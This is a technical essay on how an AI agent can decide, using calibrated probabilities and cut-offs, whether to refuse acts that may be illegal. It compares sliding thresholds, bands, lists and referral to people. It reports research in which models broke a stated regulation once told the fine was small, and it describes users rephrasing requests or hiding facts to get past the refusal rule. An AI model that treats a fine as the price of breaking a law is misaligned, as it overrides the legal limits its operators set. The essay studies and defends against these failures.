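The original estimates were very poor, so almost any correction could have improved them. For four somewhat larger models, Platt scaling fitted on another subject made the estimates worse in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse on average, but fitting on 16 local cases improved them.

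Sixteen cases were enough because these models were often wrong. But 16 cases are too few to support a cut-off of 1%, since the rate of illegality could still be 17% even if all 16 acts were lawful.

**Another area of law.** Shen's results suggest that a correction fitted to contract questions may be badly wrong for privacy questions. For one Qwen model, the best value of *b* was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. When confidence thresholds were chosen to keep errors below 20% on the science questions, errors on the misconception questions exceeded that limit for all five models, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

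**A new jurisdiction.** Here a builder may be able to keep part of the old correction. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses one line for all its sources of questions and adds a separate offset for each source:

log-odds(corrected) = α + β × log-odds(stated) + δ.

The fit penalizes large offsets, so a jurisdiction with few cases would stay close to the shared line until more cases arrive. The offset corrects a model that consistently underestimates the probability that acts are illegal under, say, Belgian law. It doesn't help if the model's estimates don't distinguish lawful from unlawful acts there.

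An amendment to a statute can make more of the requested acts illegal without changing the requests or the model's estimates. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can then guarantee calibration without new answers about which acts are illegal. If a kind of request could be illegal either 25% or 75% of the time, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows which, any single estimate is at least 25 points off in one case. The builder can read the amendment, though, so the practical solution is to put the new text in the prompt, have lawyers answer the affected test cases again under the new law, and refit.

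**A new model version.** Shen found that corrections work best when fitted to each combination of model and task. The average ECE after correction was 0.157 with one value of *b* for all models and tasks, 0.155 with a separate value for each task, and 0.072 with a separate value for each combination. A new model therefore needs its own fit on the stored test cases.

### Users who shade the facts

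Owners who learn that mentioning a lawsuit leads to a refusal may stop mentioning it. The model then estimates the probability without knowing about the lawsuit, and applying a formula to the estimate afterward cannot supply the missing information.

In the earlier deletion example, 2% of owners faced a lawsuit, and a reliable "nobody is suing us" lowered the probability of illegality from 2% to 0.5%. For owners who face a lawsuit, that probability is 75%. Suppose half of them deny being sued. Then about 1% of the owners who say nobody is suing them do face a lawsuit, and the probability of illegality for this group is 1.25%. An agent with a 1% cut-off should still decline. The denial would bring the probability below 1% only if fewer than about a third of the owners facing lawsuits denied it.

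Users can also rephrase a request until one version passes. If each wording has an independent 20% chance of producing an estimate below the cut-off, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67% of the time. An agent can counter this by linking repeated requests and keeping the highest estimate unless the user supplies a new fact the agent can check. It can also look for evidence itself, for example by searching the mailbox for letters from lawyers before deleting it.

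Some test cases should present the model with only the short, favourable account that a user might give, while the lawyers judge the full file. A correction fitted on complete and honest files will be too lenient for users who have something to hide.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability, and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. For a refusal rule, the set could be "lawful", "illegal" or both. An agent could act only when the set contains "lawful" alone, and ask a person when it contains both. *CS-WCP* (2026) similarly advises treating a large set as a refusal to decide.

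Suppose a builder has 99 labelled cases and wants the set of answers to include the correct one 90% of the time. For each case, the builder subtracts the model's probability for the correct answer from 1, then sorts the results from smallest to largest. If the 90th result is 0.8, the set for a new act includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 20%. An act with a 2% probability of illegality gets only "lawful", and one with 30% gets both answers.

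The guarantee averages over all requests, which makes it weak when illegal acts are rare. If 0.28% of acts are illegal, a system that always answers "lawful" is right 99.72% of the time and catches no violations. A builder can apply the method to illegal acts separately, but needs at least 999 known illegal acts to guarantee missing at most one in 1,000.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in tests of decision models on unfamiliar subjects and changed lists of options. The models answered only when the conformal set contained a single option, and the target was an error rate of at most 10% among those answers. A small model missed that target in 14 of 27 tests and a larger one in 9. With a learned risk score and thresholds chosen by directly testing the error rate among accepted answers, the small model missed it in 5 tests and the larger one in 3.

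Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases and labelled ones are like random draws from the same pool. An amended statute, a new jurisdiction or a user who hides facts breaks this assumption. A change in how the model is run can break it too. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained models the same, but changed how precisely the computer stored the models' numbers and how sharply their probabilities favoured the top answer. In one setup with a 90% target, the prediction sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched. When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

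*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy that gives more weight to labelled cases resembling the new ones. This weighting did better than the standard method when the subject changed. It wouldn't detect an amended statute, because cases labelled before the amendment would still closely resemble the new ones.

### An audit routine

The numbers below are a suggested starting point for a rule with cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%.

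1. **Log every decision.** Shen recommends recording the stated confidence, the corrected confidence, the threshold and the action. In one of Shen's examples, a model gave 90% confidence in its answer to a legal question about domestic violence. The correction lowered this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the question went to a person, and the model's answer was indeed wrong. For a refusal rule, the log should also include the user's account of the facts, earlier attempts at the same request, the jurisdiction, the area of law, and the versions of the model, prompt and correction.

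2. **Review a random sample every month.** At each cut-off, lawyers should examine the full files behind 300 acts that the agent performed, plus a smaller sample of those it declined. Without the declined requests, nobody would notice that a correction had become too strict.

3. **Watch for sudden changes.** Saeed and colleagues compared the options a model chose in its latest 50 decisions with their usual frequencies. This detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct answers that their other detectors missed. A refusal rule would need a longer window, because so few requests are illegal. An alarm should prompt a review of new cases, but silence doesn't show that the law is unchanged.

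4. **Refit when something relevant changes or the results drift.** A new model, prompt, jurisdiction or statute calls for a new fit before the agent relies on the estimates again. Otherwise, compare the number of illegal acts in the monthly sample with the sum of their corrected probabilities. If 300 acts have an average estimate of 0.2%, the expected number is 0.6, and three or more would occur only about 2% of the time by chance.

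5. **Test the new correction before using it.** Saeed and colleagues accept an update to a model only if it does significantly better on cases held back from training and loses no more than five points of accuracy on older ones. A builder can apply the same principle to a correction, using the logarithmic score and the losses at each cut-off, since Platt scaling may leave the model's ranking unchanged.

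6. **Suspend the rule when the sample contradicts the cut-off.** At a cut-off of 1%, seven illegal acts among 300 performed should be enough. Even if every one of those acts had a true probability of exactly 1%, seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time. At 0.1%, two are enough. The agent should then send requests at that level of gravity to a person until a new correction passes the test. It should do the same if the lawyers find that users are regularly leaving out decisive facts, because refitting the same numbers won't solve that problem.

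## Choosing between a sliding threshold and a simpler rule

The audit routine above sends every request at a given level of gravity to a person if lawyers find too many illegal acts among those the agent has performed at that level. A builder could send those requests to a person from the start, and would then need no probability estimates for them. Other simple rules use one cut-off for all requests, or a few cut-offs for broad bands of gravity. A sliding threshold works best when the estimates are accurate, but a simpler rule can do less damage when they aren't.

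### Four rules on the same requests

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 grave requests. Half have a true probability of illegality of 0.2% and half have 5%. Performing an illegal act costs *L* = 99 and declining a lawful one costs *C* = 1. The builder is choosing between four rules:

- a sliding threshold, which gives a cut-off of 1% at these costs;
- a fixed threshold of 10% for every request, grave or mild;
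- coarse bands, with a cut-off of 3% whenever an illegal act is 10 to 100 times as bad as a needless refusal;
- a list of grave classes of request, including these 1,000, that the agent always declines.

Performing the 500 safer acts has an expected loss of 500 × 0.002 × 99 = 99, and declining them has an expected loss of 500 × 0.998 = 499. For the 500 riskier acts, the expected loss is 2,475 for performing them and 475 for declining them. The best policy is to perform the safer acts and decline the riskier ones, for a total expected loss of 574.

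| Rule | Calibrated estimates | Overconfident (*b* = 2) | Underconfident (*b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding threshold (1%) | 574 | 2,574 | 974 |
| Fixed threshold (10%) | 2,574 | 2,574 | 574 |
| Coarse bands (3%) | 574 | 2,574 | 974 |
| Always decline | 974 | 974 | 974 |

The overconfident model gives the riskier acts a 0.28% probability of being illegal and the safer ones almost zero, so the agent performs all of them at every cut-off (1%, 3% and 10%). The underconfident model gives the riskier acts 18.7% and the safer ones 4.3%, so the agent declines all of them at 1% and 3%. The 10% cut-off happens to separate the two groups correctly.

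The fixed threshold therefore gets the best result only when the estimates are wrong. If the developer later releases a well-calibrated model, the loss under the fixed threshold more than quadruples, from 574 to 2,574, even though the new model looks better in every calibration test.

The coarse bands match the sliding threshold here because none of the estimates lies between 1% and 3%. In other cases, a band's cut-off is wrong for requests near the band's edges. With *L* = 99, performing an act with a probability just under 3% adds about 2 to the expected loss. At the other edge of the band, where *L* is only 10, declining an act at 3% adds about 0.7. Overconfidence with *b* = 2 can add up to 8.1 per request even with an exact cut-off, so calculating the cut-off exactly helps little if the estimates may be that far off. The losses from wrong decisions are also uncertain. Demir knows of no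 empirical estimate of how much worse a wrong legal citation is than an unnecessary review, and the harm from a wrongly deleted mailbox is probably no easier to measure.

With bands, the cut-off jumps at each boundary, so two requests with almost the same possible harm can get different answers. A user who notices this has a reason to slightly understate the harm.

### Errors that keep the order

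Both miscalibrated models in the example still rank the requests correctly. When errors preserve the ranking, the loss depends only on the effective threshold, which is the true probability at which the agent starts to decline. If this threshold moves up past a request with a true probability of *p*, the agent performs that act instead of declining it. By the formula of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, this raises the expected loss by (*C* + *L*) × |*p* − *t*| if *p* is above the correct cut-off *t*, and lowers it by the same amount if *p* is below *t*. The total loss is therefore lowest when the effective threshold equals *t*. Moving the threshold further from *t* in either direction raises the loss, or leaves it unchanged if the threshold passes no requests.

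All the rules can be compared by their effective threshold, which is zero for always declining and above 100% for performing everything. In the example, the correct threshold is 1%. With the overconfident model, the effective threshold is 9.1% under the sliding rule and 25% under the fixed rule, so both are too high and the fixed rule is further off.

This ordering holds whenever *a* = 0, the model is overconfident, and the sliding cut-off is below the fixed one, which is itself below 50%. The sliding rule is then too permissive, but its expected loss is no larger than the fixed threshold's on the same estimates. It can still do worse than always declining, which is too strict, and in the example it does so by 1,600.

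The guarantee doesn't cover mild requests for which the sliding cut-off is higher than the fixed one. If the correct cut-off is 30%, overconfidence raises the sliding rule's effective cut-off to about 40%, and raises a fixed cut-off of 10% to an effective 25%. The fixed cut-off may then cause less loss because it ends up closer to 30%.

With the underconfident model, the effective thresholds are 0.01% for the sliding rule and 1.2% for the fixed one. The fixed cut-off is ten times too high, but the model's estimates are also too high, so the two errors nearly cancel at this level of gravity, though they would not at another.

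DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a similar result for an agent that chooses between acting and asking a person. If the agent's confidence is too high or too low by a constant amount, its expected loss grows with that amount.

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, prove a result that favours bands. If a medical risk score ranks patients correctly, then among the corrected versions that preserve the ranking, a version gives the best possible decisions at a given cut-off if and only if it is calibrated there. A rule with three bands therefore needs accurate estimates at three points, whereas a sliding threshold needs them at every cut-off it might use.

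Mishra and colleagues use this to improve the correction itself. One of their methods fits the usual straight line but gives more weight to cases near the cut-off. This makes the fit less precise, because cases further away count for less. A builder who uses bands could fit one such line for each band.

### Errors that change the order

The argument fails when a model gives some riskier acts lower estimates than safer ones. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 requests, the model mistakes a share *s* of the safer acts for riskier ones, and the same share of the riskier acts for safer ones. With a cut-off of 1%, the expected loss is

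574 + 2,400 × *s*.

If *s* is more than one in six, always declining does better than the rule. If *s* is more than five in six, performing everything also does better. If every act is misrated, the rule's loss is 2,974.

The estimates are unlikely to rank requests in completely reversed order, but the hard-easy effect can reverse the order of some. In the earlier illustration, a hard request with a true probability of 40% gets an estimate of 15%, while an easy request with a true probability of 8% gets an estimate of 19.5%. Any cut-off between the two estimates makes the agent perform the riskier act and decline the safer one. Applying the same correction to both can't fix this, because it keeps them in the same order. Separate corrections for hard and easy requests might fix it, if the agent can tell which is which.

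### Decision curves

Doctors face a similar choice between using a risk model, treating every patient and treating none. Medical statisticians compare these policies with decision-curve analysis, which scores each one by its net benefit. For a refusal rule with cut-off *t*, the formula is

net benefit = (illegal acts declined − lawful acts declined × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / all requests.

At a cut-off of 1%, refusing a lawful act counts as a loss 1/99 the size of the gain from preventing an illegal one. In the example, the sliding threshold with calibrated estimates declines 25 illegal acts and 475 lawful ones, for a net benefit of 0.0202. Declining everything has a net benefit of 0.0162, and performing everything has a net benefit of 0. A decision curve plots the net benefit of each policy over a range of cut-offs, so an auditor can see where using the estimates does more harm than ignoring them.

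The two failures that Van Calster and Vickers found in their simulations also occur in practice. Among patients referred for a prostate biopsy, a model that underestimated the risk was sometimes worse than treating everyone as positive, and another that overestimated it was sometimes worse than treating everyone as negative. In the simulations, miscalibration did less damage when the model ranked patients well, and when the cut-off was near the overall rate of the disease.

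They also recalibrated the Norwegian cancer model that had done badly on American patients. Afterwards it was no longer worse than either simple policy. They based the correction on the same American patients they used to evaluate the model, so the model would probably do somewhat less well on new ones.

An auditor can make the same comparison without drawing a curve. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, shows that it reduces to two checks on the acts above and below the cut-off:

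- Among the acts the agent declined, the share that was illegal should be higher than the cut-off. Otherwise, performing everything would have done at least as well.
- Among the acts the agent performed, the share that was illegal should be lower than the cut-off. Otherwise, declining everything would have done at least as well.

If lawyers find that four of 300 acts an agent performed with a cut-off of 1% were illegal, the rate is 1.3%, and declining all 300 would have been better. But a true rate of 1% would produce four or more illegal acts about a third of the time, so a narrow failure is a reason to review more cases before changing the rule. Passing both checks shows only that the rule beats the two simple policies, and a different cut-off or a better correction might still do much better.

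To see how much better, an auditor can hold fixed the weight given to each kind of error and try every cut-off on the uncorrected estimates. Any order-preserving correction has the same effect as moving the cut-off, so the best result is the most any such correction could achieve. Mishra and colleagues plot this for one pair of weights. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding the best achievable result at every cut-off to the decision curve. If the two curves are close together, further recalibration isn't worth the effort.

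Millard and colleagues also warn against adding up net benefit across cut-offs, which an auditor might do for a sliding threshold because it uses so many. Net benefit counts every prevented illegal act as 1, whether the harm would have been 9 times or 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. The sum would therefore treat the café's newsletters and the valve maker's complaints as equally important. An auditor who wants a single total should instead add up expected losses, measured in needless refusals as in the table above, and weight them by the number of requests at each level of gravity.

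### The case for simple rules

In announcing Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that specific rules and bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. An auditor can test a rule against a listed class of acts by sending requests from that class and counting how many the agent performs. The auditor doesn't have to establish whether each act would have been illegal, so the shortage of labelled cases at very low probabilities doesn't matter for this test.

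An agent is also harder to talk out of refusing when the act is in a listed class. Suppose an owner asks an agent to delete complaint records at a medical device company and says that nobody is suing. Under a probability rule, that claim can lower the estimated probability that the deletion is illegal from 2% to 0.5%, even if the claim is false. It has no effect if the agent always declines to delete such records.

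Probability rules can also let information affect a decision when it shouldn't. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent might learn to use a stand-in for a protected characteristic. If it has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman, and so break anti-discrimination law itself. With a sliding threshold, such bias is more likely to matter at low cut-offs, where a small difference in the estimate decides the outcome. Defining a class by the act and the records involved reduces this risk, though the people who write the list can also discriminate.

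A list still requires a probability judgment, which the person who writes the list makes. Always declining is better than always performing when the rate of illegality in the class is above *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is 0.1% for the valve maker. Whoever puts the deletion of device complaints on the list has therefore judged, perhaps without noticing, that more than one such deletion in 1,000 is illegal. Leaving aircraft maintenance records off the list is also a judgment, and a list contains no figure that an auditor could check or that someone could update after a court decision.

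Under the rule, the agent treats every request in a class the same way, whatever the other details. It declines even if two complete backups of the valve maker's mailbox exist and the retention period has ended. Anthropic acknowledges that people or models can apply bright lines badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly, which is why the constitution relies mostly on judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to understand the considerations well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action where the rules would fail.

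Users can also dispute the class. The valve maker might say that the mailbox holds only marketing material. The agent then has to estimate a probability again, but without a cut-off. A workable list defines its classes by something the agent can verify, such as the company's registration or the folder where the messages are stored.

### When a penalty becomes a price

A sliding threshold needs a figure for the harm. The easiest way to supply one is to write it into the agent's instructions, but that can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation requiring certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

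When no penalty was mentioned, ten of the models chose a certified supplier in every trial where they named a supplier, and an eleventh did so 96% of the time. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five models stayed at 100%. Several others fell by 4 to 21 percentage points, but with at most 25 trials per condition, most of those changes could be due to chance.

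When the fine was larger and an audit likely, Gemini returned to 100% compliance. It seems to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the regulation, and complied when that price was too high. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents were late to collect their children from daycare more often after the centres introduced a fine.

The wording of the rule also mattered. When the instructions only stated that the regulation existed, the small fine lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 60% to 8% and Kimi K2.5's from 93% to 40%. The fine had no effect on Grok when the rule was phrased as a command. Builders therefore can't assume that a result from one wording holds for another.

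Poor calibration did not cause these failures. The instructions said that the law required a certified supplier, so the probability of illegality was close to 100% and any sensible cut-off would have led the agent to decline. The models that switched seem to have based their choice on whether breaking the law would be profitable. A sliding threshold is meant for a different decision, how to act when it is unclear whether something is illegal. The two decisions are easy to confuse in a prompt because both involve a probability and a loss. *L* should therefore represent the harm an illegal act would do, never the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

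For models like Gemini and Gemma, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of the prompt. A builder can go further and ask the model only for the probability of illegality. Ordinary software then stores the costs and applies the cut-off, so the model doesn't have to do arithmetic or consider the costs.

Other evidence supports taking the weighing away from the model. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ten models could either answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. When the researchers applied the correct cut-off to each model's stated confidence, every model scored better on a set of very difficult questions with penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 nano's average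 score, adjusted for penalty size, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169.

All ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models were so overconfident on these questions that even the correct sliding rule did worse than always abstaining, as in the example of the 1,000 requests.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also differ in when they hand a decision to a person. They gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with how accurate a prediction in that situation would be. GPT-5 mini handed half of its decisions to a person only when accuracy fell to about 53%, while GPT-5 nano did so at 91%. Telling GPT-5 mini that a mistake is four times as bad as asking for help, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct choices from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training Qwen3.5-9B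 to write out the calculation raised its share to 100%, even on a subject left out of the training. When the prompt no longer stated the accuracy, the share fell to about 84% because the model made up the figure. Software can do the calculation without training, so the model only needs to supply the probability.

### What referral costs

Referring a request to a person takes time and money, and the person can be wrong. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *m* the share of illegal acts that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of lawful acts that the reviewer blocks. The expected cost of a referral is

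*r* + *p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*.

The agent should refer a request for review when the loss from review is lower than both the expected loss from performing the act, *p* × *L*, and the expected loss from declining it, (1 − *p*) × *C*. The table gives the range of *p* where this holds for *L* = 99 and *C* = 1. On this scale, a review loss of 0.1 is a tenth of the loss from a needless refusal. The last column shows the loss from referring all 1,000 requests in the example.

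| Review cost | Reviewer's error rate (*m* and *f*) | Refer when the probability is between | Loss from referring all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1% and 90% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.16% and 14% | 277 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5% and 50% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.58% and 7.6% | 677 |

In every row, referring all requests costs less than the 974 from always declining, and this result doesn't depend on the model's calibration. With the most expensive and least reliable review, referring everything costs more than the 574 from a calibrated sliding threshold. The best policy in that case is to perform the safer acts and refer only the riskier ones, which costs about 497.

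Each range also has an upper end, above which the agent should decline without asking for review. With a 5% error rate and a review cost of 0.5, that limit is 7.6%, because a reviewer who approves one illegal act in twenty would let too many through. Sending the most suspicious requests to a tired or hurried reviewer may do more harm than refusing them outright.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a simpler formula for an agent that has finished its work. The agent should ask for review if its chance of being right is below the reviewer's reliability minus the ratio of the review cost to the cost of a mistake. With a reliability of 95%, a review cost of 0.5 and a mistake cost of 99, the limit is about 94.5%, so an agent that is 98% sure an act is lawful would go ahead. Under the formula above, it would refer the act, because a 2% chance of illegality is within the referral range.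 The results differ because the simpler formula assigns a cost of 99 to every mistake by the reviewer, although a needless refusal costs only 1. A refusal rule therefore needs separate costs for wrongly allowing an act and needlessly refusing one.

However grave the possible harm, a review is never worth more than the loss from a needless refusal, because the agent can always decline instead. If a lawyer's opinion costs more than the café owner would lose by keeping old newsletters, the agent shouldn't buy one. It can ask the owner a question, which takes almost no effort. When reviewers are scarce, they should concentrate on requests where a mistaken refusal would do the most harm, and among those on the ones closest to the cut-off, where even the better choice between performing and declining has its highest expected loss.

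In Demir's results on legal work, requiring a second model to agree with Gemini caused about 1.1 extra unnecessary reviews for each wrong citation it prevented. By this rough estimate, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, which it nearly always is. These figures understate the total workload because Demir counts only reviews of questions for which the right holding was available.

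### Matching the rule to the test results

A builder can choose a different rule for each level of seriousness, since the same estimates may be well tested at a cut-off of 10% but untested at 0.1%. Under every rule, the agent declines clearly illegal acts and the cut-offs stay outside the model's prompt.

| Test result at this level of gravity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Acts with higher estimates aren't illegal more often | Ignore the estimates. Refer the whole class, or decline it if nobody can review it |
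| The ranking is sound, but there are too few labelled cases to test the cut-off | Refer or decline the class while collecting cases |
| The ranking is sound and there are enough cases, but the estimates are wrong | Correct the estimates and test them on new cases; refer until they pass |
| The estimates pass both of Hoessly's checks, with some margin, at a few cut-offs | Coarse bands with those cut-offs |
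| The estimates pass across the whole range, and expected losses are clearly lower than with bands | Sliding threshold |

The first test is whether the model gives higher estimates to acts that are more likely to be illegal, because recalibration can't fix a poor ranking. If the model fails this test but a large sample shows that the overall rate of illegality in a class of acts is below the cut-off, the agent can perform acts in that class without consulting the estimates.

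For the most serious harms, the second row is the most likely result. To support a cut-off of 0.1%, builders need about 3,000 cases with no illegal acts, and few will have that many for one kind of request. Bands should suit most other harms. A fixed threshold makes sense only where all the requests an agent receives are about equally serious, in which case it is the same as a sliding one.

In the deletion example, the café's request belongs in a band with a cut-off of about 10%, which a builder can test with a few hundred ordinary requests. The probability that the deletion is illegal is 2%, so the agent deletes the newsletters. The valve maker's request belongs to a listed class with a cut-off of 0.1%. Asking the owner about a lawsuit isn't enough, because even a reliable "no" leaves a 0.5% probability that the deletion is illegal, which is still above the cut-off. If a review does a tenth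 as much harm as a needless refusal and the reviewer blocks 5% of lawful acts, referral is better than declining only if the reviewer approves fewer than about 4% of illegal ones. Without a reviewer that careful, the agent should keep the e-mails.
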